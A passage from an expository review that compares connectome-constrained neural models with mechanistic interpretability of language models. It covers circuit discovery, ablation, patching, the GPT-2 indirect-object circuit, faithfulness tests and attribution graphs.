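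The smell pathway also behaved unrealistically. Any odour activated about 68% of the mushroom body's Kenyon cells, compared with 5–10% in real flies, and the activity continued after the odour was gone. To bring the proportion down to about 6%, the researchers had to reduce the output of one class of neurons to 15% of what its synapse counts implied.

This correction mattered for learning. Minnick and colleagues weakened certain synapses whenever a simulated punishment accompanied an odour, and afterwards none of the 20 flies approached the odour. In the uncorrected network, punishment alone had the same effect, so the flies had not learned to associate the two. In the corrected network, the flies avoided the odour only after it had been paired with punishment.

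One test in the body was run with the steering formulas switched off. With the odour receptors active, stimulating the steering neuron DNa01 on either side turned the body towards that side, as in real flies. The rewired networks did not reproduce these opposite turns. DNa01 steers partly by reducing leg activity, so it needs some existing activity to reduce.

The exact wiring may matter more for some predictions than for others. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) reports that in the fly larva, the number and weight of a neuron's connections govern the overall size of the response, while the exact wiring governs where inputs go.

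### Training the unknown parameters on a task

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) searched for parameters that would let their network detect motion, rather than giving every neuron the same parameters. They modelled 64 cell types in the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion, with 45,669 neurons and 1.5 million connections. Neurons of the same type share a time constant and a resting voltage, and each pair of connected types shares one strength per synapse, which leaves only 734 free parameters.

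The researchers trained the model to estimate motion in video clips, without using any recordings of neurons. They repeated the training 50 times, then compared the ten best models with published measurements from 26 studies.

Some visual neurons respond more strongly when a spot brightens, and others when it darkens. The median of the models' responses gave the right preference for all 32 cell types whose preference is known, and the single best model got 30 right. The models also correctly predicted that the cell types T4 and T5 detect motion, T4 for bright edges and T5 for dark ones.

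Models with the real connectome and random parameters also predicted the bright or dark preferences accurately, so those predictions depend mainly on the signs of the connections and little on training. But the untrained models predicted motion detection poorly, as did trained models built with only the connections between cell types, not those between individual cells. Detecting motion involves comparing signals that arrive at different times, so we expect it to depend more on time constants and connection strengths.

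Even the trained parameters were not unique. One subtype, T4c, responds to upward motion in real flies. The 50 models fell into three groups for this cell:

| Response of T4c in the model | Average error on the motion task |
|---|---|
| Prefers upward motion, as in real flies | 5.297 |
| Prefers downward motion | 5.316 |
| No preferred direction | 5.357 |

The first two groups have the same wiring and almost the same error, but their T4c cells prefer opposite directions. Mi4 and Mi9, two of the cells that inhibit T4c, swap their preferences for light and dark between the groups. An experimenter who measured only T4c's preferred direction could reject the wrong group and so learn the correct preferences of Mi4 and Mi9.

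Lappalainen and colleagues suspected that the fly's sparse wiring helped, because a network with fewer connections has fewer strengths to estimate. They tested this by building artificial networks that classify handwritten digits, then training new networks with the same wiring on the same task. The median correlation between neurons in the original and new networks was 0.85 when 10% of the possible connections existed, but 0.38 when 80% did. When the new networks also received noisy estimates of the connection strengths, the correlation was above 0.9 at every density. A connectome with reliable strengths may therefore be enough to predict activity in a dense network, but a list of connections alone probably isn't.

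### Many parameter sets for one rhythm

Neuroscientists call it degeneracy when many different mechanisms produce the same behaviour. The classic demonstration comes from a small group of neurons that control part of a crustacean's stomach. They produce the pyloric rhythm, in which three kinds of cell (PD, LP and PY) fire bursts of spikes in turn. The circuit's wiring has been known for decades.

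Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, simulated the circuit with one model neuron for each kind of cell and seven synapses. They chose five versions of the PD neuron, five of LP and six of PY, which differed in the numbers of their ion channels. They also gave four of the synapses five possible strengths each, and the other three synapses six. Simulating every combination required

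5 × 5 × 6 × 5⁴ × 6³ = 20,250,000 circuits

About a fifth of these, 4,047,375 circuits, produced bursts in the right order. The researchers then applied a stricter test based on recordings from 99 lobsters. They required 15 features of the rhythm, such as its period and the length of each burst, to be within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average. The test was still passed by 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the total.

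The successful circuits included all 150 combinations of model neurons. Six of the seven synapses could have any strength tested, from zero to 100 nanosiemens, which is strong enough to hold the receiving neuron's voltage almost fixed. The seventh, from LP to PY, exceeded 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1% of the successful circuits. We can therefore infer something about the strength of that synapse from the rhythm, but very little about any other single synapse. Whether a circuit produces the rhythm depends heavily on how its neurons and synapses are combined, and changing the neurons while keeping the same synapses could destroy it.

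These counts depend on the values the researchers chose to test. They selected neurons that already behaved like real PD, LP and PY cells, so 2.2% is not the share of all conceivable circuits that would work. Some synapses had a strength of zero, so the successful circuits did not all have the same wiring. The degeneracy remained when the researchers defined the rhythm more narrowly. They picked three circuits, one with a fast rhythm, one medium and one slow, and found between 207 and 633 circuits that matched each one to within 10% on all 15 features.

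In *Models wagging the dog*, Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues use their own experiments and models to critically examine the conclusion that real animals differ this much. But even if every lobster turns out to use the same circuit, we cannot tell from a recording of a normal rhythm which of the 452,516 possible circuits produced it.

Perturbations can distinguish some of the alternatives. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* describes how injecting current into a network of oscillating neurons shifts their timing, which reveals connection strengths that can't be inferred from the normal rhythm. Prinz and colleagues also expected fewer circuits to pass if each had to keep working under the chemicals that alter the rhythm in a living animal. Later, *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* examined 100 models with different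 parameters and similar rhythms, and found that changes to ion channels disrupted the rhythms more than changes to synapses did.

### When a few recordings are enough

If a task and a wiring diagram leave several mechanisms possible, recording some of the neurons may rule out incorrect mechanisms. *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (Beiran and Litwin-Kumar, 2025) develops a theory of when this works. Beiran described the method in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, a 2024 talk for the van Vreeswijk Theoretical Neuroscience Seminar. A simulated "teacher" network represents the brain. A "student" network has the same connections but different neuron and synapse properties, and the researchers train it to reproduce the teacher's activity.

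Training the student to do the teacher's task often did not give it the teacher's dynamics. But when the researchers also trained it on recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons, its activity came to agree with the teacher's, including in neurons they had not recorded.

A small example shows why the connectome makes this possible. Suppose neuron A excites neuron B with a weight of 2 and neuron C with a weight of 3, and that the activity of B and C equals their input. If we don't know A's activity but record B at 4, then A must be at 2 and C must be at 6. Without the two weights, a model could match B perfectly and still give C any value. This is presumably why Beiran found that models with and without a connectome have qualitatively different sets of solutions.

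If B in the same example multiplies its input by an unknown factor, there are two unknowns and only one recording, so we would need recordings from other neurons or conditions. If C also receives input from a neuron D that has no effect on any recorded neuron, we cannot infer D's activity by recording B. The choice of which neurons to record therefore matters, and Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's theory can rank neurons by how much recording them would reveal about the rest.

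A more serious condition is that the student has the teacher's exact connections and the right kind of equations, while a modeller of a real brain has neither. The theory shows that a few recordings can compensate for unknown properties of the neurons, but not for missing connections. Still, the model fitted to the worm's connectome accurately predicted the activity of neurons withheld from it, which suggests that the approach can work despite some errors in the wiring diagram.

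### Sufficient for which task?

Researchers could try to avoid the unknown parameters by looking for a small part of the connectome that is enough for a behaviour. In *ApproxBrain*, Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026) tested an earlier claim that 148 neurons of the fly's nerve cord can produce a walking rhythm. They ran the circuit in its original simulator with 32 sets of parameters that they had not used in their search, and it passed every time. Removing any one of its three interneurons (neurons that are neither inputs nor motor outputs) made it fail.

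When the researchers accepted a slightly larger loss of rhythm, other circuits of 148 or 149 neurons also passed. When they changed the task, the best circuits they found for the two tasks shared only 3 of the 11 interneurons that appeared in either. The original 148 neurons also reportedly kept the rhythm, but its frequency no longer changed with the strength of the stimulus. A claim that a circuit is sufficient therefore needs to specify the task and the permitted error. Mahdavi and colleagues stress that their results apply to the simulator and do not show which neurons a living fly needs.

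### A simulated fish with a known mechanism

With a real animal, nobody can fully check whether an accurate model has found the right mechanism. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski, 2026) therefore used a simulated zebrafish larva whose connections were all known. Like real larvae, it turns and swims to follow moving patterns. The models had to predict the activity of 36 units in its visual and movement circuits, in three groups: an early visual group, a late visual group that receives signals from the early one, and four command units that control swimming and turning.

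The researchers recorded the fish watching four patterns of motion. They used three for training and ordinary testing, and kept the fourth to test the models on something new. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, wrote and repeatedly revised the code for candidate models, and a search program kept building on those that best predicted the responses to the three familiar patterns.

Before the search, Lueckmann and colleagues showed that a prediction score can rank the true mechanism below a trivial guess. When they ran the fish's actual equations from its recent neural activity but left out what the fish was seeing, the predictions were worse than guessing that every unit would keep its present value. Without input, units in the early visual group lose 1% of their activity each millisecond, so a unit at 0.8 should fall to about 0.06 after 256 milliseconds. In the fish, the moving pattern continues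 and may keep the unit near 0.8, which would make the guess of no change more accurate. With the visual input included, the true equations were almost perfect.

All the models in the search received the visual input. The best one had errors almost ten times smaller than standard forecasting methods did on new stretches of the three familiar patterns. Its accuracy dropped sharply on the fourth pattern, even though the instructions to Gemini stated that the test would include unfamiliar patterns.

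The researchers then examined the model's mechanism by calculating how a small change in each unit would affect every other unit one step later. In the fish, the late visual units depend on the early ones and not on one another. The model had largely missed the connections from the early units and instead predicted the late units from their own past activity. This statistical shortcut works for familiar patterns, because the late units' activity follows regularities in the model's training data, but it can fail when a new pattern breaks those regularities.

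In a second search, the researchers told Gemini which units belonged to each group and which early units connected to which late ones, but not the signs or strengths of these connections. The best model from this search did much better on the fourth pattern and recovered the correct signs and relative strengths. Its error in estimating the connections was more than 30 times smaller than the unconstrained model's, and its error in predicting how the circuit recovers from a disturbance was more than five times smaller. This advantage held across the 50 best models from each search. The biologically constrained models that Sourmpis and colleagues tested had a similar advantage.

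Besides a wiring diagram, the hints gave Gemini the visual input matched to each early unit, the fact that swimming changes how quickly these units respond, and the fact that the late units have no memory of their own. An anatomist could not learn all of this from a map of synapses. The fish's circuit is also small, and the recordings contained every unit the models had to predict, with almost no noise. Lueckmann and colleagues have shown that under these favourable conditions, structural knowledge can turn a model that forecasts well into a nearly correct mechanism. For real brains, they recommend giving models the connectome and the sensory input, then judging them mainly on new kinds of stimulus or on perturbations.

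## Circuits for single tasks in language models

Researchers who study a language model have its complete wiring and clean recordings, as Lueckmann and colleagues did with their simulated fish. But there is so much to explain that many of them choose one narrow task and look for the few components that carry it out.

To explain how a language model performs a single task, researchers treat the model as a graph. Each attention head and each MLP is a node, and an arrow runs from one node to another if the second can use the first one's output. Since later layers can use the output of all earlier ones, almost every component has an arrow to every later one. Knowing a transformer's full wiring therefore helps predict very little. A circuit is a subgraph, a subset of the nodes and arrows, that researchers claim is responsible for one behaviour.

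### Ablation and patching

Ablation tests whether a behaviour needs a component by replacing the component's output with a neutral value. Mean ablation uses the component's average output instead of zero, because zero may be far from anything that later layers normally receive. For example, if a head outputs 5 for one name and 7 for another, setting its output to 6 removes only the information about which name it was, while setting it to 0 could disrupt the model for reasons unrelated to names.

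Activation patching replaces a component's output with the output it had on a different text. It takes three runs of the model:

1. Run the model on the original text and store every activation.
2. Run it on an altered text that lacks the information of interest, and store those activations too.
3. Run it on the original text again, but give one head the output it had on the altered text. Let everything after that head recompute, and measure how much the answer changes.

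If the answer gets much worse, the head was carrying information that differs between the two texts. Researchers can also patch an original activation into the altered run to see whether it restores the answer.

Activation patching measures a head's total effect, including any effect that passes through other heads. The signal propagation atlas of the worm C. elegans similarly combines every path between two neurons. Path patching isolates the direct effect by holding all the other heads at their original values, so the change can reach its target only directly or through MLPs.

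### How GPT-2 small chooses between two names

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used these methods on GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 144 attention heads that is tiny by current standards. They gave it unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object.

Before a model calculates probabilities, it gives every token a score called a logit. Wang and colleagues measured performance as the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the wrong one. A difference of d makes the correct name eᵈ times as probable as the wrong one. Across 100,000 sentences, the average difference was 3.56, which corresponds to a probability ratio of about 35, and the model gave the correct name the higher score 99.3% of the time.

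The researchers worked backwards from the output. They used path patching to find three heads in the late layers that attend to "Mary" and copy the name into the output. They then looked for heads that influence where these three attend, and found four that steer them away from "John". They repeated the search and found heads that detect that "John" appears twice. Together, the heads carry out a simple algorithm: find the names, discard the repeated one, and output the other.

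The full circuit has 26 heads:

| Type of head | Number | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | At the word after the first "John", record that "John" came before it |
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", mark the position of the first |
| Induction | 4 | Do the same, using the previous token heads' records |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Steer the name movers away from the repeated subject, "John" |
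| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy the name into the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Help to replace the name movers if these are ablated |

For some of these heads, Wang and colleagues also measured what information they carry. The S-inhibition heads send two signals, one for which name is repeated and one for where it first appeared. The researchers patched in outputs from sentences where one or both signals were wrong, and summarised the results as

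logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

Each signal is 1 when correct and −1 when reversed, and the name signal is 0 when it refers to an unrelated name. When both signals are reversed, the formula gives −3.30. The measured difference was −3.16, so the model strongly preferred "John". The formula was derived from these same measurements, so the close match is a good fit and not a prediction. But the formula describes how strongly each signal affects the output, which a list of heads leaves out.

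### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit in three ways. In the formulas below, M is the full model, C is the circuit, and F is the average logit difference. To calculate F(C), they mean-ablated every head outside the circuit, using averages from sentences with three different names. These averages keep the grammar of the sentence but remove the repeated name.

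Faithfulness asks whether the circuit performs as well as the model:

|F(M) − F(C)| should be small

The result was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference.

A circuit can pass this test and still omit parts that the model uses. Suppose a model has two identical routes to the answer, and either is enough. A circuit containing only one of them is perfectly faithful, but if we remove that route from both the circuit and the model, the circuit fails while the model still works. GPT-2 small has this kind of redundancy. Ablating all three name mover heads reduced the logit difference by only 5%, which led to the discovery of the backup heads. Sea urchin embryos that lack *pmar1* recover through a backup connection in much the same way.

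Completeness therefore asks whether the circuit and the model stay alike when both lose the same heads, K:

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small for every K in the circuit

There are far too many sets of heads to check them all. The circuit did well when Wang and colleagues removed random sets or whole types of head. But when they searched for the worst sets, the gap between the circuit and the full model reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so the circuit is incomplete by their own definition.

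Minimality asks whether every head is needed. For each head v, there should be some set K for which removing v as well makes a difference:

|F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)| should be large for some K

Every head passed, but some contributed only 1% of the original logit difference.

A simpler circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative heads, had a faithfulness gap of 0.1, so it matched the model better than the full circuit did. It did worse than the full circuit when random sets of heads or whole types of head were removed, and about equally badly in the worst case. A high faithfulness score is therefore a poor guide to how much of the mechanism a circuit contains.

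Even a circuit that passed every completeness test would be far from a complete account of the model. The tests cover one task with 15 sentence templates, and they measure only the difference between the two names' logits. GPT-2 small gives the correct name an average probability of only 49%, and the logit difference ignores the large share of probability that goes to words other than the two names. The circuit also leaves out the MLPs, which kept running normally in every test. The model can't do the task if all the MLPs after the first layer are ablated, but Wang and colleagues do not explain what these MLPs contribute.

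### A prediction from the circuit

The circuit led to one successful prediction about new text. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues added a middle sentence about Mary having a good day, and the model wrongly ranked "John" above "Mary" 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence was about John instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the added length did not explain the increase.

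This is better evidence than another faithfulness score because the new sentences differ from those used to find the circuit. However, the prediction is only that errors will increase, not how many there will be. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of these sentences without the circuit. They also found that the S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary", which their analysis had not covered.

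### Are circuits consistent and specific?

Patching components one at a time is slow, so newer methods estimate all the effects at once. They typically multiply the change in each component's activation by how sensitive the answer is to that component. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) used two such methods, EAP-IG and RelP, to find circuits for six tasks in five models of 2 to 4 billion weights. The tasks included addition, Boolean logic, science questions and the indirect object task.

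For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they selected the 10% of components with the highest estimated effects. The task's circuit consisted of the components selected for at least half of the examples. They then measured reuse, which is the share of each example's selected components that belong to the task's circuit. They also measured the specificity gap, which is how much further accuracy falls when they ablate a task's own circuit instead of another task's. They did this twice, once with heads and whole MLPs as the components and once with individual neurons inside the MLPs.

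| Measure | Heads and whole MLPs | Individual MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median reuse, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Median reuse, RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Specificity gap, RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits made of large components were consistent across examples but hardly specific to their task, while circuits made of neurons were more specific but less consistent. The result for large components is partly due to coarse ablation, since removing a whole MLP removes everything it does for every task. In Llama-3.2-3B, the six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLPs.

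There were exceptions. Ablating the components found only in addition's circuits removed 95% of the accuracy on addition, compared with 25% on the other tasks. Ablating the neuron circuit for the indirect object task left accuracy on that task unchanged, as one might expect if the model performs it mostly with attention heads.

The disagreement between the two methods is more worrying. Li and Subramani measured overlap as the number of components two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. So the choice of method affected the result more than the choice of task did, and a list of components from one method is weak evidence about how a model does a particular task.

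### One circuit that contains two mechanisms

A circuit also depends on the examples researchers use to find it. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested what happens when those examples come from two tasks at once. One task was addition. In the other, the model reads which object is in which box and then has to name the object in one of them. They scored each circuit with a common version of faithfulness:

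faithfulness = (circuit − everything ablated) / (full model − everything ablated)

Each term is a logit difference. The score is 1 if the circuit matches the full model and 0 if it does no better than a model with everything ablated. Like R², it can be negative. These are the scores for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with 5% of the arrows in each circuit:

| Examples used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
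|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The addition circuit doesn't work on the box task and the box circuit barely works on addition, so the model seems to handle the two tasks differently. The circuit found from mixed examples does well on both, but it shares about 15% of its arrows with only the addition circuit, 55% with only the box circuit, and 28% with both. A researcher who had only the mixed circuit and its high scores could easily mistake it for a single mechanism.

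A circuit can also fail on other versions of the task it was found on, and this may go unnoticed. Rai and colleagues made 32 variants of four tasks, changing features such as the sentence structure or the number of people mentioned. They compared 136 pairs of variants across three models, testing each variant's circuit on the other variant. Both circuits transferred in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. Some losses were large. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for recalling the first object in a list scored 0.93 on that position but 0.27 on the eighth. However, they counted any loss larger than sampling noise as a failure, so some failures may be minor.

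One proposal is to group examples that seem to use similar components before looking for circuits. This separated the variants well in the seven pairs where neither circuit transferred, but in the other pairs it was not consistently better than random grouping.

### Different circuits that share one mechanism

Two different circuits can implement the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task in which a model sees a list of words, then the start of the same list again, and has to continue it. They varied only how common the words were. They extracted 75 circuits, using five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, five sets of words and three repeats.

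In the largest model, circuits for words of different frequency had an overlap of only 0.37. Circuits from repeated runs at the same frequency had an overlap of 0.39, so most of the variation came from the extraction process.

The researchers then tested whether the remaining differences mattered. They started with the arrows that appeared for all five sets of words and added those that appeared for only one set. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 0.756 on the set the added arrows came from and by 0.733 on the others. Across the five models, the gain on the other sets was 81% to 97% of the gain on the original set. The arrows that appeared for at least three sets alone recovered almost all of a circuit's accuracy in every model except the smallest. A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement gave similar results.

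To check that the test could detect separate mechanisms, they also trained small transformers to either copy from the text or answer from a memorised table, depending on the first token. Ablation confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two tasks. In those six, arrows specific to one task gave no benefit on the other, so the test did detect the difference.

These results are compatible with those of Rai and colleagues, who changed the form of the problem as well as the words, but they suggest caution in interpreting the 86 pairs in which only one circuit transferred. In the largest Pythia model, circuits for rarer words scored 92.1% on common words, while circuits for common words scored 71.7% on rarer ones, even though all the evidence pointed to a shared mechanism. The seven pairs with no transfer in either direction are much better evidence of separate mechanisms.

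Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that a common way of scoring circuits overstates their accuracy. It keeps all of a component's outgoing arrows if the circuit contains any of them. Scoring the arrows common to all five sets this way raised their accuracy by 0.22 to 0.85, depending on the model. Wang and colleagues kept whole heads, so their 87% comes from this more lenient kind of test.

One real effect of word frequency was that the models' answers settled in later layers for rare words than for common ones, even though the circuits were interchangeable. A circuit lists connections between components, so it does not include this difference in timing.

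### Predicting whether a skill carries over

Most of these studies test whether a circuit describes a model correctly. De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, used circuits to predict whether a model that can solve problems in one format can also solve them in another, which a user would care about. They gave 13 models the same 2,000 addition and subtraction problems in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. Median accuracy was 87.4% for digits, 36.4% for English, 17.9% for Spanish and 6.8% for Italian.

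For each model and format, the study identified the 1% of MLP neurons that mattered most. Models whose English circuit overlapped more with their digit circuit were more accurate in English (r = 0.75). The correlation was weaker for Spanish (r = 0.58) and Italian (r = 0.47, not statistically significant). With only 13 models, these figures are imprecise. The models also ranged from 0.6 to 32 billion weights, so differences in general ability could explain some of the correlation.

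Comparing problems within a single model avoids that objection. De Varda and colleagues measured how strongly the model relied on its digit circuit for each word problem. The model was more likely to solve the problems on which it relied more on the circuit, with median correlations of 0.38 in English, 0.32 in Spanish and 0.29 in Italian.

They then compared this measure with simpler ones in Llama-3.1-8B. The best of these was output entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Entropy is low when one token has nearly all the probability. Computing it requires no knowledge of the model's internals.

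| Format | Variation in correctness explained by circuit use | Explained by output entropy |
|---|---|---|
| English | 11.0% | 11.9% |
| Spanish | 5.3% | 20.4% |
| Italian | 6.0% | 11.1% |

The circuit measure added some information that entropy did not contain, and it predicted correctness at least as well as classifiers trained on the model's activations to do so. But entropy is the better first choice for someone who only wants to know whether an answer is right.

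The circuit measure was also better at predicting failure than success. When a model hardly used its digit circuit, it almost always got the problem wrong, but when it used the circuit heavily, it still often failed. This asymmetry is partly because failure was so common. For the median model in Italian, always predicting "wrong" would be right about 93% of the time. De Varda and colleagues say they have no theory of why overlap predicts accuracy or when it should stop doing so.

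### Several explanations that pass the same tests

There may be no single right circuit for a task. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough that they could check every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

This network contained 85 different circuits that computed XOR perfectly. On average, the units in each circuit could be labeled as logic gates, such as AND or OR, in 535.8 different ways that fitted their activity on every input. That makes more than 45,000 explanations of one tiny network.

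An even smaller network shows how this can happen. It has inputs A and B and two hidden units:

h₁ = max(0, A + B − 0.5)

h₂ = max(0, 1.5 − A − B)

output = 3 − 2h₁ − 2h₂

| Inputs equal to 1 | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| One | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |

If we count a unit as on when it is at least 0.5, then h₁ is on when at least one input is 1, h₂ is on when the inputs are not both 1, and the output is 1 when both units are on. If the threshold is 1.5 instead, then h₁ is on when both inputs are 1, h₂ is on when neither is 1, and the output is 1 when both units are off. Both explanations are correct for every input, but they describe different algorithms.

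A perturbation can distinguish these two explanations. Suppose one input is 1 and we hold h₁ at 0. The first explanation predicts that the output turns off, and the second predicts that it stays on. The output is 2, so the second is right in this case.

Perturbation doesn't always show which algorithm a network uses, however. Méloux and colleagues also began with two candidate algorithms for XOR and looked for places in their network that could be carrying them out. An algorithm passed if the network responded as it predicted whenever they replaced an intermediate value with the value from another input. Both algorithms passed, in a total of 159 different ways.

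The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. The median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000 as the width of the hidden layers increased from two units to five. It fell when a network had to compute several functions at once, so large models, which perform many tasks, may be less ambiguous. But the last few layers of a larger network for recognising handwritten digits still contained 3,209 valid circuits.

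Researchers already know every weight in the XOR network, so they can reduce the number of explanations only by setting stricter tests or by deciding that some of the differences don't matter. The degeneracy of the pyloric rhythm is a different problem, because better measurements of a lobster could show which of the simulated circuits resemble its own.

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) take the second approach. They test whether two models use the same algorithm without having to state what it is. They create variants of each model by changing components outside its circuit, which should leave the algorithm intact. If two models share an algorithm, the activations of one model's variants should resemble those of the other model about as closely as they resemble one another.

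On the indirect object task, the average similarity was 0.73 within the Pythia family and 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, but 0.13 between the two. A researcher could therefore study a small Pythia model and expect the result to apply to a larger one, but should not expect the GPT-2 circuit to apply to either. The method worked well on six hand-written algorithms for another task, but with real models it depends on correctly identifying which components are outside the circuit.

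### What circuits can and cannot predict

Researchers can use circuits to predict average results on texts similar to those used to find them, such as how ablating a type of head will change performance. They can sometimes predict the direction of an effect on new text, as with the repeated "Mary", and get some warning that a skill will not carry over to another format. They have not used circuits to predict a model's exact output, and the best-known circuit fails badly for some combinations of ablated heads. A circuit-level description therefore does not fully account for what the model does on the task, let alone for the whole model.

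Wang and colleagues compare their circuit to a model organism in biology, a narrow case that researchers study closely to discover things that hold more widely. Later researchers have found backup heads in other settings, which gives this view some support. The comparison justifies using circuits as a source of ideas, but each idea still has to be tested in other models.

Another reply, from Li and Subramani, is that circuits may overlap because models reuse the same components for many tasks. This seems plausible, particularly for the MLPs. The overlap would then come from the model itself rather than from a fault in the method, but the shared components would need their own explanation, which a circuit for one task does not provide.

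Méloux and colleagues consider a more pragmatic view, that it may not matter if many explanations pass the same tests, as long as they allow people to predict and control the model. This is reasonable when the competing explanations agree about the case at hand. In the two-unit network, they agree on every input but disagree when someone holds h₁ at 0, so an engineer who plans to change the network needs to know which explanation still holds after that change.

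Collecting circuits for more tasks would not remove these limits. Researchers choose the tasks in advance, and most text that a language model reads and writes falls outside them. To predict what a model does with the rest, they need a description that starts from the whole model.

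## Decompositions of whole language models

To find such a description, some researchers build a more readable copy of a model, some split up the model's own weights, and others train new models to be easier to read.

### A readable copy of the model

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaced a model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder of millions of features. Each feature reads the vector at one layer and can add to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The transcoder is trained to reproduce the real MLPs' outputs with as few active features as possible, which tends to make each feature easier to interpret.

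The largest version for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, of which about 88 were active on each token. Its reconstruction error was 11.5%, which roughly means that the features did not account for 11.5% of the variation in the MLPs' outputs. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, a version with 30 million features had an error of 21.7%.

Errors compound from layer to layer when the features replace all the MLPs at once. The copy of the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on about 50% of test prompts. The researchers left out prompts on which the original was wrong or more than 80% confident, so agreement on ordinary text is presumably higher.

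More recent transcoders have similar gaps. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several on Qwen3-8B, and the best left 27% of the variance unexplained with 360 active features per token. It had only about 1.2 million features, so it isn't directly comparable with the one for Haiku. The middle layers were the hardest to reproduce. When every layer had the same number of active features, the error was 5–12% in the first few layers but over 40% in layers 15 to 19. Letting the transcoder use more features in the harder layers reduced the error there by less than two percentage points.

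### Attribution graphs

To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues make the copy's output exactly match the original model's. At every layer and position, they add an error term, the difference between the real MLP output and the features' reconstruction of it. They also fix the attention patterns at the values the original model computed for that prompt. The error terms guarantee the match, so it isn't evidence that the features are right.

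With attention fixed, the input to a feature is a sum of contributions. Suppose two earlier features have activations of 2 and 3 and connect to a later one with weights of 0.5 and −0.2, and an error term adds 0.4. The later feature's input is 1 − 0.6 + 0.4 = 0.8. An attribution graph shows each contribution as an arrow, and the arrows form paths from the prompt's tokens through the features to the output. Error terms have outgoing arrows but no incoming ones, because the features don't explain where the errors come from.

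The researchers score a graph in two ways. Completeness is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from features or tokens instead of error terms, with more weight on influential nodes. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens. Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from one feature, that feature gets 80% from a second feature, and the second gets 80% from a token, with error terms supplying the rest each time. Completeness is 0.8, but the replacement score is 0.8³, or about 0.51.

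For one prompt that the researchers present as representative, completeness was 0.80 and the replacement score was 0.61. Nearly 40% of the influence on the output therefore started at error terms. Full graphs are too large to read, sometimes with millions of arrows, so researchers remove the less influential parts. Cutting another prompt's graph from 236 nodes to 27 lowered its completeness from 0.87 to 0.58.

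A graph describes the copy, so Ameisen and colleagues used perturbations to test whether the original works the same way. They ablated features in the original and compared the effects on other features with the influence shown in the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graphs predicted fairly well which effects would be larger, but they were worse at predicting exact effects. One layer after a perturbation, the copy and the original had changed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions), but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. The errors grew over later layers, and the predicted size of an effect could be badly wrong.

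Larger transcoders reproduced undisturbed activity better but were, if anything, slightly worse on this test. A better fit to undisturbed activity didn't guarantee a better mechanism, as was also true of the generic models of spiking neurons and the first search on the simulated fish. In the case studies, perturbing features usually had the expected effect, but the researchers typically perturbed groups of features together and used the layer where the effect was largest, which makes the test easier to pass.

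The graphs can also fail on unusual prompts, where a prediction would be most useful. Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitalization, and it refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph couldn't show what triggered the refusal.

Graphs for single prompts also don't combine easily into an account of the model. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and found no feature that was active on all twelve. They can also list the weights between features without reference to any prompt, and they compare this list to a connectome. The list made sense for two-digit addition, where, for example, features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" both fed into features for numbers ending in 5. In most other areas it was hard to interpret, partly because many of the weights are interference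 between unrelated features.

### What fixed attention leaves out

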